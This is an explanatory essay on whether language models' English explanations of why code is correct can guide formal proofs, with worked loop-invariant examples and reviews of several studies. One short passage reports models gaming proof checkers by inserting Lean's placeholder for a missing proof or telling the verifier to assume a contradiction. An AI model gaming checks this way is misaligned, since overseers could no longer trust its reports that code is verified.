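# Can a coding model's explanation of why its code is correct guide a formal proof?

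## Programs, specifications, proofs and explanations

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what it should. Testing compares a program's results with the expected ones for chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every permitted input, including cases nobody thought to try. The obstacle has been the labour that proofs require. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

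Language models that write code can now write many such proofs too, and on request they will also explain in natural language why a program is correct. Such an explanation is a *justification*. Justifications are easier to produce than formal proofs, so it would be convenient if a justification could serve as the plan for a proof. Jason Gross, who was then founding a company to automate program proofs, assumed roughly this in the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), crediting models with a "basically correct skeleton" of the reasoning. Whether the assumption holds depends on what a proof needs and what an explanation contains, both of which can be shown with a five-line program.

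### What there is to prove

A program is correct only relative to a *specification*, a precise formal statement of what it must do. A specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which describes the states in which the program may start, and a *postcondition*, which describes the state in which it must finish. The standard notation goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Whoever calls the program must make the precondition true, and whoever writes the program may rely on it but must ensure that the postcondition holds.

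For code without loops, the proof is close to mechanical. Hoare's rule for assignment is that a statement about x holds after x := f if the same statement, with f in place of x, held before it. For example, s ≤ 10 holds after s := s + 1 if s + 1 ≤ 10 held before it. Applying the rule repeatedly, from the postcondition back to the first line, leaves a logical formula with no program in it. If that formula follows from the precondition, the code is correct. A formula that one must prove to show that the code meets its specification is a *proof obligation*.

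This procedure does not work for loops, because in general nobody can tell in advance how many times a loop will run. Proofs about loops therefore use a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. *Loops and invariants*, a chapter of the manual for the Rust verifier Verus, explains that if a loop makes ten passes, its invariant has to be true eleven times. Hoare's rule for loops requires checking only one pass. If running the body once leaves the invariant true whenever the invariant and the loop condition both hold, then when the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop condition is false. The rule does not supply the invariant, so a person or a machine has to find it.

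Two sorts of software check such arguments. In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people or models write proofs in a formal language and the software checks every step. An *automated verifier*, such as Dafny or SPARK, turns code annotated with conditions and invariants into proof obligations and tries to prove them automatically. It usually passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs or refutations of formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. The two sorts now overlap. Slides from Lean (2026) list tools that generate proof obligations inside Lean, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs. The slides also describe an automatic proof command, modelled on SMT solvers, whose output Lean can check like any other proof.

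### A worked example

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n+1)/2. The variables are integers of unlimited size. When n = 4, i takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and s takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The final value of s satisfies the postcondition, since 4 × 5/2 = 10.

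The proof uses an invariant with two halves:

s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n.

At the start, i and s are both 0. The first half becomes 0 = 0 × 1/2, which is true. The second becomes 0 ≤ n, which is the precondition.

For preservation, suppose that the invariant holds and that the loop is about to make another pass, so that i < n. Write i′ and s′ for the values after the pass. Then i′ = i + 1, and

s′ = s + i′ = i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2 = i′(i′+1)/2,

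which is the first half of the invariant again, for the new values. As for the second half, i and n are integers, so i < n gives i + 1 ≤ n, that is, i′ ≤ n.

The loop exits when i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant still holds, so i ≤ n, and therefore i = n. Substituting n for i in the first half of the invariant gives s = n(n+1)/2, which is the postcondition.

The invariant does not show that the loop terminates. Hoare pointed out that P {Q} R guarantees R only if Q finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies it whatever R is. Deleting the loop body, for example, would preserve the invariant, but the program would then run forever for any positive n. Termination therefore needs a separate argument. Here, n − i decreases by 1 on each pass and cannot fall below 0 because i ≤ n, so the loop must end. Dafny requires such a decreasing quantity for ordinary loops and can usually guess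 it.

Automated verifiers go through the same steps. The *Tutorial* for Creusot, another verifier of Rust programs, uses nearly this loop and shows the five proof obligations that the tool generates from it. Three are the ones above: the invariant on entry, the invariant after a pass, and the postcondition at the exit. The other two require that neither addition overflow, because a computer's integers have a largest value. With i ≤ n as the only invariant, the solvers can prove that the addition to i is safe, but nothing restricts s, so the addition to s and the postcondition stay unproved. Once the user adds the formula for s, all five obligations can be proved. The specification also now has a precondition that n(n+1)/2 must fit into 64 bits. Prusti's *Loop Invariants* has a version with signed integers, where the user has to write the requirement that the input is not negative, and where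 the tool reports that the postcondition might not hold as long as the loop has no invariant. AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK verifier, advises that a good invariant should be strong enough to exclude run-time errors inside the loop, such as overflow, as well as being true at the start, staying true after each pass and implying the postcondition.

### Three justifications of the same loop

Imagine that a model, asked why the program is correct, produces one of these answers.

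- *Justification A.* "The loop keeps s equal to the sum of the numbers from 1 to i, which is i(i+1)/2. Since n is not negative, i starts at or below n, and it grows by 1 only while it is below n, so it never passes n. When the loop stops, i is exactly n, and s is n(n+1)/2."
- *Justification B.* "The loop keeps s equal to the sum of the numbers from 1 to i, which is i(i+1)/2. It stops as soon as i is no longer below n, and s is then the sum we want."
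- *Justification C.* "The loop keeps s equal to i(i+1)/2, and i never passes n. When it stops, i is exactly n, so the program gives n(n+1)/2 for every integer n."

All three explanations read well, and a hurried reviewer might accept any of them. The results differ when the explanations are turned into invariants and checked against the steps of the proof.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | holds | holds | fails: without n ≥ 0, nothing gives 0 ≤ n |
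| Preservation | holds | holds | holds |
| Exit | holds | fails: i ≥ n does not give i = n | holds |

C is false. With n = −2, the loop never runs and s stays at 0, but the formula gives (−2)(−1)/2 = 1. This input is a *counterexample*, an input or execution on which the code violates its specification, here the overly broad one that C implies. The error is easy to miss because with n = −1 the loop doesn't run either, but the formula gives 0, so the result happens to be correct.

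B's statements about the program are all true if n is not negative, but they omit the bound i ≤ n, which the proof needs. When the loop exits, a prover can use only s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≥ n. These facts also allow a state with n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15, where the postcondition requires s = 6. The program never reaches that state, so the code is not at fault, but the prover cannot rule the state out without i ≤ n. The Dafny guide shows the same failure in a simpler loop that counts up to n. Given only the invariant that i is never negative, Dafny cannot prove that i equals n after the loop. Such gaps survive in well-written explanations because human readers supply the missing bound without noticing.

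A justification is *accurate* if its claims are true of the code, and *complete* if it contains every fact that the formal proof needs beyond routine steps. A is both, and B is accurate but incomplete. C is inaccurate, but it is arguably a better guide than B because it includes both halves of the invariant and can be fixed by adding one precondition. An answer such as "the program adds up the numbers correctly" would be accurate but useless to a prover. Counting the true sentences in a model's explanations is therefore a poor measure of how much they help with a proof.

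Both properties also depend on things outside the English explanation. Accuracy, for example, can depend on the size of the integers. The loop in the Verus manual uses 32-bit numbers, so the sum fits only up to n = 92,681. Justification A is true of the program above but false of this 32-bit version for any larger n.

Completeness varies with the tool, because tools differ in what they can prove without help. To show that the addition does not overflow, the Verus version uses a lemma (an auxiliary theorem) that a larger number never has a smaller triangular sum, which few people would think to mention. Verus also checks each loop separately from the function around it, so by default the user has to repeat in the invariant any precondition that the loop relies on. In the Creusot tutorial, a variant of the program with a different kind of loop fails verification when the invariant is written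 in its natural form, possibly because the solvers have trouble with division. It passes once the user multiplies both sides by 2. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, so nobody could have predicted the difference from an English account of why the sum is right.

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of verification system affects success. They gave models matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in three systems and had them write both the code and the proof, with up to 15 rounds of repair. Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Newer models have overtaken it, so the gaps between the systems are more informative than the scores themselves. The scores measure the proof as well as the code, since a correct program with one missing invariant counts as a failure.

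A third property, *process faithfulness*, is whether an explanation reports how the model in fact arrived at its output. The proof does not depend on it. Suppose the model wrote the summation program itself and then gave justification A. It may have arrived at the loop by reasoning about s and i, or it may have reproduced a common textbook loop and put the reasoning together afterwards. If it copied the loop, A is unfaithful as a report of the loop's origin, but the proof is still valid because no step of it mentions the model. Conversely, "I used the usual loop for sums of this kind" could be a faithful report, but a prover could not use it. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will write next, or to find out whether it had some other aim. When a model explains code that a person wrote, its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful only to how the model reached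 its verdict on the code.

### What the explanation is for

How much an error in a justification matters depends on how the justification is used. It might provide candidate invariants and lemmas for the proof, help in choosing what to prove, or have to persuade a reader when there is no proof.

Suggesting steps is the safest of these uses. The justification serves as a *proof sketch*, an informal outline that names the main steps and leaves the details to be filled in. Before language models existed, Hoare expected that, with strong enough general rules, a formal proof would shrink to little more than an informal indication of how to construct one. He also thought that a proof would help explain why a program works, whereas the hope about models is that an explanation will help construct the proof.

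Nobody has to believe an explanation that only guides a proof. If the model suggests a wrong invariant, some obligation will stay unproved. If it suggests the right one, the finished proof is valid without the explanation. A *sound* checker accepts only valid proofs, so it will reject the start step of justification C however persuasive the prose around it. Kleppmann argues on this ground that proof writing suits language models particularly well, because it does not matter if they hallucinate when the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. An explanation's value as a guide therefore depends on how often its hints save work, while trust in the result rests on the checker and the specification.

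A verifier's rejection is weaker evidence than its acceptance. According to the guide to Dafny, verification fails mainly because the specification does not fit the code or because the tool cannot find the proof. Telling these causes apart can be hard. A solver may also keep running without returning an answer. So when a proof built on a model's justification fails, the justification may still have been accurate, and even complete by the standards of a human mathematician.

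Engineers have to work to make a proof assistant sound, and they reduce the problem by concentrating trust in a small part of the software. In Rocq, the commands users write to build a proof can be arbitrarily elaborate, because they produce a proof term, an explicit record of the whole argument, which a small kernel checks. Lean has the same design, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that its proofs can also go to independent checkers. Small kernels can still have faults. Release notes from Lean (2026), dated July 28, describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The fault was discovered after Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. The developers published a fix an hour after they received the report, according to their account as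 excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. One independent checker did not share the fault, but Kumar found a different one in it.

Models can get past a proof checker in simpler ways than exploiting a kernel bug. Zhao and colleagues found models using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Anyone relying on the result has to forbid such tricks.

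Errors in a justification are harder to catch when it helps to choose what to prove. If someone followed C and left out the precondition, the verifier would reject the program and expose the mistake. A specification that is too weak causes no such failure. Suppose a model explained the summation program by saying that the result is never smaller than n, and someone made s ≥ n the postcondition. The statement is true and the proof would succeed, but a program that returned n would pass too. The Dafny guide has a similar example, a function meant to compute absolute values whose only requirement is that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets that requirement. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become automatic, the difficulty of verification will shift to making sure that the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

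When a programmer asks a model whether some code is right and reads the answer, no checker catches errors in the justification. The programmer can go through the argument or try a few inputs. Someone who tried justification C on n = 4, n = 0 and n = −1 would get the right sum each time.

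## The claim that models already supply a correct skeleton

Jason Gross had spent years writing program proofs by hand before he took up this question. During his doctorate, he worked on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. He also helps develop Rocq. In the March 2025 AXRP interview, he discussed what kept the language models of the time from writing proofs about something as large as Linux.

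Gross thought reasoning ability was no longer the problem. Program proofs are far longer than mathematics olympiad proofs and more tedious to check, but the reasoning in them is simpler. Proving that a program never reads past the end of an array, for example, may require going through 100,000 cases. Gross considered the search for loop invariants perhaps the most interesting part, but still very simple compared with olympiad problems. He had been trying out OpenAI's o1 and found that frontier models could basically write such proofs already, at least if he showed them similar examples and passed on the proof assistant's error messages. The older GPT-4o often misread those messages, while o1 was much better at relating a local error to the structure of the whole proof.

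Building on this, he said that someone who asked o3 why a program satisfies a property would probably get a basically correct skeleton of the argument, for any kind of program reasoning already in the literature. The smaller o3-mini had only just come out, so he seems to have been predicting what the full model would do more than reporting results. As evidence, he said that GPT-4o, and sometimes even GPT-3.5, gave "pretty decent explanations" of how Python code works. That left the engineering problem of turning a basically correct English explanation into a full proof.

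Gross did not expect that to be easy. Models have seen much less text in the languages of proof assistants than in Python, and proofs must be exactly right. He noted that models learned early to judge whether a text is positive or negative because a slightly wrong answer to that question is still roughly right. Code has to be more precise, but a fix in one place can often make up for a fault in another. That may not be possible for a proof with one wrong step or a theorem with a slightly wrong statement. He hoped to train models to repair failed proofs, and he was optimistic that they could turn nearly correct proofs into correct ones because proof assistants give detailed error messages.

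Proofs are also long, traditionally 10 to 100 lines for each line of code. Linux has about 30 million lines, so a proof about it might need 300 million to 3 billion. Gross thought this would matter much less once machines wrote the proofs, since it is easier to buy computation than to hire engineers with doctorates. But proof assistants might be too slow to check proofs that long. Checking time often grows faster than the code does, and his thesis includes a proof that would have taken over 4,000 millennia to check. He blamed nearly all of this on the proof assistants' software. Checking time depends on incidental details, such as how many hypotheses the proof tracks at once, and he guessed that no more than two performance engineers had worked on the proof assistant Rocq in its roughly 40 years.

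### What he argues and what he assumes

These obstacles all arise in turning the English explanation into a formal proof, and Gross gives reasons for each, partly from his own research. He says much less about the explanation itself, offering only an observation about Python and an inference from it.

The inference assumes that explaining what code does is much the same skill as explaining why it satisfies a property. "The loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n" is a decent explanation of the summation program, and probably the one most programmers would want, but it contains neither half of the invariant. People who ask for an explanation of Python code rarely have a proof in mind, so their satisfaction is some evidence that the explanations are accurate but almost no evidence that they include everything a proof needs.

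Gross also discusses near misses only as a problem for the formal proof, but an English argument can be nearly right too. Sometimes the error is harmless, as with justification C, which lacked only a precondition. But an explanation can consist mostly of true sentences and still have the wrong central idea. Repairing the failed step then doesn't help, because the whole plan has to be replaced.

He makes a more consequential assumption when he imagines asking the model *why* a program satisfies its property, namely that it does. This is a safe assumption for programs in the verification literature, since somebody has proved it. But new code may have a bug that violates the property. In that case no correct skeleton exists, and if the model supplies a skeleton anyway, the prover will try to prove a false statement. That can waste a lot of time. At Category Labs, which works on a blockchain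 client, a single proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025.

Much stronger models now exist, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) gives some indication of how they handle faulty code. The study used 21 known logic bugs from established open-source projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug makes software break a rule it should follow, usually without crashing. (Anthropic calls such rules invariants, in a broader sense than loop invariants.) In one of four methods, Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal proofs that the code was correct, which are essentially justifications. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model which rule the code should obey, and eight when the model had to infer the rule from the source code.

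The result is encouraging for Gross's version of the task, in which the programmer supplies the property, but it is weaker evidence about the proofs themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the faulty and patched versions behaved differently. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning. But the model had three runs at each bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run, so it could have made many mistaken arguments before it succeeded. Memory may also have helped, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall, without seeing any code, at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024.

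### Translation on its own

Gross was noncommittal about hard cases. He said "Maybe. Maybe not." about whether o3 could produce a verified Rust compiler, given a verified C compiler and the Rust compiler's source code. He gave the same answer about whether the models of the time could turn o3's reasoning into formal proofs if that reasoning was right. To find out where models fail, he proposed starting with the easier task of moving proofs from one proof assistant to another, where the reasoning is known to be correct because a proof assistant has already checked it. He said he would be extremely surprised if models with the right training data could not do this.

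Theorem, the company Gross founded with Rajashree Agrawal, published a large translation trial in February 2026. The trial produced *lf-lean*, a Lean version of *Logical Foundations*, which is a Rocq textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning about programs. The models translated the textbook's definitions and theorem statements, but not the proofs of ordinary theorems. They then had to write new proofs that each Lean translation matches its Rocq original. This differed somewhat from the trial Gross had described, in which a finished proof would serve as the template for another.

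First, a program called rocq-dove reads a piece of Rocq source and generates the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean translation. Another tool converts the translation back into Rocq, and the model writes a Rocq proof that the original and the converted version are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem and uses no unsupported assumptions. If the attempt fails, the model revises the translation or the proof and tries again. Humans review the generator once and never have to decide what counts as correct for an individual statement.

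In Theorem's definition of "equivalent", two datatypes A and B match if there are functions from A to B and from B to A that undo each other. A value in A then matches the value in B that the first function sends it to. This test is too weak for theorem statements, because it makes all true statements match. The proposition "True" would pass as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. The definition therefore also requires the parts of the statements to correspond. A statement of the form F(A, B) must become some F′(A′, B′), where A matches A′, B matches B′, and F and F′ give matching results for any matching inputs.

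A mixture of frontier models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and held up the other 33. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models used those solutions to finish the rest. Theorem estimates that people working without AI would have needed about 2.75 person-years, including 2.5 for the proofs, and claims a speed-up of over 350 times on the proofs. The human estimate is extrapolated from the pace of past verification projects, and the 15 hours exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the software that ran the models.

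The way Theorem divided the work mattered a great deal, because over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, one of them on 61, and models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine dependencies at once. Theorem therefore gave them the dependencies that had already passed and asked only for the next piece. Long pieces were still hard. Theorem graded difficulty mainly by how much computation a solution took, and it graded no statement that added 20 or more lines of Rocq as easy. The proofs were about as long as Gross had predicted, with some 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of source, or roughly 36 to one.

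All this supports his view that models can work through long program proofs when they have an exact goal and detailed error messages. He later told VentureBeat that AI now writes all the proofs that used to require engineers with doctorates. By October 2026, Theorem was working with Anthropic on proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers this work.

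lf-lean provides little evidence about whether a model's own explanation of a program is correct. Its procedure uses no English explanations. The models started from formal text that stated every condition explicitly, whereas the skeleton in Gross's argument is what one has before such text exists. The procedure also does not check whether the source statements are true. If the textbook contained a false theorem, a faithful translation would also be false and would still pass.

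The models had to reason to prove the equivalences, often by working recursively through a program's structure. But the 97% counts only the final results of their attempts. They produced about 7 million lines of Rocq proofs, and Theorem published about 727,000 lines of Rocq. Part of the difference may be duplication, but the published proofs also leave out any wrong ideas from failed attempts. A programmer who asks for one explanation gets the model's first idea, which may be wrong.

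The Rocq source also gave the models more guidance than an English paragraph about why a loop works would, because such a paragraph has no comparable structure to copy. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, attached a "very big" caveat to the result: the equivalence test is so strict that it pushes models towards translations with the same structure as the original, even where this makes for unnatural Lean.

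### Relying on the checker instead

Martin Kleppmann's December 2025 forecast depends much less on what models understand than Gross's claim does. Kleppmann wants models to prove their code correct so that people don't have to review it, and he relies on the proof checker to reject any invalid proof they produce. He could therefore be right even if Gross is wrong about the skeleton, though his forecast depends on other assumptions.

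Kleppmann's argument requires a sound checker, and of the things it requires, this now looks the least doubtful. He thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small checker that is itself verified. The kernel fault that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 shows that checkers can fail, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The article is about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude's help and announced in November 2026. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, so mathematicians have to rely on the checker. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence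 in it.

The retries also have to succeed at a reasonable cost, because Kleppmann's case is largely economic. He argues that in most projects bugs have been cheaper than the proofs that would eliminate them, and that formal verification will become mainstream because models make proofs cheaper. Failed attempts add to the cost of a proof. If a model is mostly wrong about why the code works, the checker will keep rejecting its proofs until somebody stops paying for retries, and the software will remain unverified. The quality of the skeleton therefore still matters to Kleppmann's forecast, but only because it affects cost. Faulty code makes the problem worse, because no number of retries will produce a valid proof that it meets a correct specification.

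Finally, this works only if the nonsense is confined to the proof. Kleppmann imagines that models will also help write specifications by translating between English and formal language. He concedes that subtleties could get lost but thinks this is a "manageable risk", without saying how to manage it. In lf-lean, rocq-dove could derive each specification mechanically because the source was already formal. When the requirement exists only in English, a person or a model has to interpret it, and a persuasive but mistaken account of the code's purpose can end up in the theorem.

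### Explanations for people who cannot read the code

Kleppmann hopes that programmers will eventually ignore generated code, as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had argued a few months earlier, in a Purdue University paper called *Position*, that a coding system should deliver a justification with its code, so that people can read that instead. They had in mind users who describe what they want in plain language and cannot inspect the result. Formal verification does not help such users much, they argued, because writing specifications and proofs takes expertise.

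Xu and colleagues set two requirements for a justification. *Cognitive alignment* means that it is in natural language and follows human patterns of reasoning, so that a non-expert can evaluate it. *Semantic faithfulness* means that it reflects the system's internal process and that software can verify it against the code. The second requirement combines process faithfulness with accuracy, but the paper's own example shows that an explanation can be faithful to the process and still be inaccurate. In the example, a website should accept only .png files as profile pictures. The program checks the name of an uploaded file, but on one path it saves the file even when the check fails. Suppose that a model classifies the code as safe because of the *if* statement. The explanation "I consider this safe because it checks the file type" would correctly describe how the model reached its verdict,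 but the verdict would be wrong. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of semantic faithfulness, so in this case at least they are judging the explanation by what the program does.

They suggest improving justifications by changing the rewards models receive in training. One reward would go only to justifications that explicitly discuss a known requirement, such as the restriction to .png files. Another would go to consistent justifications for two versions of a program that behave identically, such as one that doesn't check the file type and one that only logs a warning. Both ideas seem sensible, but neither would guarantee accuracy. A model can discuss the .png rule even though the code doesn't enforce it, and it can consistently call both versions safe when neither is.

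The proposed check on the finished justification therefore matters more. Explainability techniques, which estimate which parts of an input influenced a model's output, would link each element of the English text to particular pieces of the program. The system would then express the model's reasoning as formal rules about those pieces and compare the rules with what the program does. In the example, a rule that the *if* statement makes uploads safe would conflict with the path that saves the file regardless.

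The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so whether this can work is an open question. The explainability techniques would have to be reliable for complicated code, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have evaluated the faithfulness of models' reasoning only on simple tasks. Their two requirements may also conflict. An explanation is easy to follow partly because it omits what people take for granted, and the bound i ≤ n is the sort of fact it would omit. A prover would get stuck on such an explanation, even though it may serve a user well.

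Converting English into rules looks like the hardest part. The check may reject a true explanation if the conversion drops one of its conditions, or approve an explanation that is false as written if the conversion adds a missing condition.

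## A Gemini agent's explanations of C++ code, checked by a logic program

Xu and colleagues proposed turning a model's explanation into formal rules and comparing them with the code, but did not test this. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar working system, which they released in September 2025 and presented at a workshop in June 2026. An AI agent answers, in English, a question about C++ code, a language model rewrites the answer as formal claims, and a logic program tests whether the claims support the answer.

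The agent explained existing code, mostly from Google's internal projects and from questions raised in code reviews. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash in one experiment and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other. According to Google's changelog (2026), the company shut down 2.0 Flash in June 2026, restricted the 2.5 models to existing users in September and released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The agent's error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The checking method also has a weakness that would show up less often with a better model but would not go away.

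### From English to facts

The agent can search the code and print files. It is instructed to confirm its assumptions in the source and to include snippets, file names and line numbers in its explanation. To check an explanation of a memory error, a model first collects any code that the explanation relies on but does not quote. It then writes a *trace*, a list of the lines a value passes through on its way to the error. In this step, the model is instructed to use the code to fill in any links missing from the explanation. The checker therefore receives a more complete argument than a programmer would find in the explanation.

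Next, the model rewrites the trace in Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and rules for deriving more facts. It has to use a fixed vocabulary, which includes one kind of fact for a variable that has no value yet, another for the use of a variable, and another for the movement of a value from one line to the next. Soufflé, a program that runs Datalog, then checks whether the facts satisfy a *verification condition*, a formal statement of what the explanation has to establish.

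The following is a simplified version of an example in the paper. Someone asks whether this program ever passes a number other than 0 to the function `output`:

```
1  a = 0;
2  d = 7;
3  output(d);
4  c = a;
5  output(c);
```

The agent's claims become five facts, and the researchers supply two rules:

```
zero("a", 1).
nonzero("d", 2).
output("d", 3).
copy("c", "a", 4).
output("c", 5).

nonzero(x, l) :- copy(x, y, l), nonzero(y, k), k < l.
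unsafe()      :- output(x, l), nonzero(x, k), k < l.
```

The numbers in the facts are line numbers, and `:-` means "if". The first rule marks a copy of a nonzero variable as nonzero. The second marks the program as unsafe if it outputs a variable that an earlier line made nonzero. Soufflé derives `unsafe` from d, which gets its value on line 2 and goes to `output` on line 3. It does not derive `unsafe` from c, because c is a copy of a.

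Rules this simple can also reject a correct answer. They don't account for overwritten values, so if the program set d back to 0 just before line 3, Soufflé would still derive `unsafe` from line 2.

### Where an uninitialised value came from

In the first experiment, the agent explained 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. MemorySanitizer, a tool that detects such errors while a program runs, had already found all of them. (It belongs to the Clang compiler, and it can also track where the offending value originated.) The agent received the stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress when the error occurred. It did not have to decide whether the code was faulty, only to explain how the fault arose. The verification condition was that there exist expressions x and y and lines k and l for which these three facts hold:

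uninitialized(x, k), flow(x, k, y, l), use(y, l).

That is, something with no value on line k flowed to line l, where the program used it. In one case, the facts described an audio buffer's path from its allocation on line 375 of one file to its use on line 2,538 of another.

The researchers ran the agent five times on each bug, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker at first confirmed only 18 of those. The rest failed because Gemini left facts out of the Datalog, even when the explanation and the trace contained them. When the researchers repeated the conversion up to five times and pooled the facts, the number rose to 36. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the conversion, the checker confirmed 27 in a single pass.

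The 36 confirmed explanations cover 13 of the 20 bugs, the result Sistla and colleagues give in their summary. For each of those 13 bugs, at least one of the five explanations passed. The checker failed to confirm the other 52 of the 88 valid explanations, or 59%. These failures reflect the translation into Datalog more than the agent's reasoning, but anyone hoping to build a proof on an English argument faces the same translation problem.

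The checker did not confirm any of the 12 explanations that the expert had rejected. This is encouraging, but 12 is a small number and the pooling step carries a risk. Sistla and colleagues consider pooling sound in practice, because each pass only adds missing facts and the formal check would catch inconsistencies. But the condition requires only some chain from an uninitialised variable to a use. Extra facts can only create such chains, so a single invented `flow` in any pass could make the checker confirm a bad explanation.

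### Whether two programs are equivalent

In the second experiment, the agent was given 20 pairs of slightly different programs and had to say whether the change in each pair affected what the code does. Twelve pairs came from CRQBench, a collection of questions drawn from code-review comments. Seven came from adapting C code to a compiler extension that prevents out-of-bounds memory access, and the researchers wrote one themselves. They chose 15 pairs because their Datalog vocabulary could express everything relevant, and five because it could not or because the agent did not fetch enough of the code. The success rates therefore partly reflect this choice.

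Checking equivalence requires many more facts than checking a single trace, since the two programs could differ on any path. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded where each program defines and uses its variables, how values flow, and which conditions control which lines. It also matched the variables of the two programs. The verification condition was that if both programs start from the same state, every relevant variable ends with an equivalent value in both. Soufflé does not model what operators and library functions do, so it treats two expressions as equal only if they apply the same operation to equal arguments.

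The agent gave the wrong verdict on eight pairs of programs. It called six of these pairs equivalent when they were not, and the researchers attributed these mistakes to three kinds of error.

One mistake was guessing what a library function does. A program tested `has_value()` on a message, and its variant tested that `IsEmpty()` was false. The agent assumed that the two tests were equivalent. It repeated the mistake when the researchers supplied both definitions, although `has_value()` reads a flag and `IsEmpty()` checks whether the message is zero bytes long. A message that is present but empty would presumably pass only the `has_value()` test.

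In another pair, both programs set up a cache and return early if they cannot get the memory. The original records the cache's size after that check, but the variant records it before, so after a failure the variant leaves behind a size for a cache that does not exist. The agent conveniently assumed that the calling function, which it had not been shown, would deal with this.

The third kind of error was misreading the code itself, and the researchers' own example shows how a missed case can cause it. Two loops scan a string from position `start`, and they differ only in the order of their tests:

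```
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)   // original
for (i = start; i < len && str[i] != 0; i++)   // variant
```

The order matters because C++ evaluates the left side of `&&` first and skips the right side if the left is false (C++ standard, *Logical AND operator*). The original therefore reads a character before it checks whether the position is in range. The agent argued that when `i` reaches `len`, the original stops because it reads the zero that ends the string, while the variant stops because `i < len` is false. It concluded that both loops cover "the exact same range of indices".

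For example, the string "cat" has a `len` of 3 and occupies four bytes, at positions 0 to 3, with the terminating zero in the last. If `start` is 0, both loops visit positions 0, 1 and 2. The original then reads the zero at position 3, which is allowed, and the variant stops without reading it. If `start` is 3, the original again reads the terminator safely, and neither loop body runs. But if `start` is 5, the original reads `str[5]`, which lies outside the string, while the variant reads nothing because 5 is not less than 3.

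The agent's argument covers only the case where i starts at or below `len`, and when `start` is 5, i never equals `len`. A test that compared results could easily miss the difference. The original's second condition fails whatever byte it reads at position 5, so the loop body does not run, and the results differ only if the illegal read crashes the program or does other damage. With the precondition start ≤ len and a terminator at position `len`, the agent's argument would be correct. Justification C of the summation program had the same kind of gap.

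Whether callers respect that precondition depends on code outside the example. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a fragment of code is neither true nor false until someone specifies which ways of completing the fragment are allowed. In their example, a function saves a pointer to the field `a` of a structure, fills the structure with zeros and returns the first element of `a`. The result is always 0 if `a` is an array inside the structure, but not necessarily if `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere. On this view, the agent was right about the string loops if every allowed caller keeps `start` within `len`, and wrong otherwise.

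Liu and colleagues also have evidence that missing context causes real mistakes. In July 2026 they took 12 false bug reports that the developers of cURL, a data-transfer tool, had listed as "AI slop". They asked GPT-5.4 to turn the relevant function into a complete program that showed the supposed bug. It succeeded for four of the reports, each time by assuming something unrealistic. When the researchers stated the missing conditions, such as that a time is never negative, it found no such program for any of the 12. Missing context does not explain every mistake, though, since Gemini still confused `has_value()` with `IsEmpty()` after reading both definitions.

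### What the checker caught

The checker rejected all six false claims of equivalence. Its complete results were these:

| Agent's verdict | Correct answer | Pairs | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | equivalent | 6 | confirmed 3, rejected 3 |
| not equivalent | not equivalent | 6 | confirmed 6 |
| equivalent | not equivalent | 6 | rejected 6 |
| not equivalent | equivalent | 2 | confirmed 2 |

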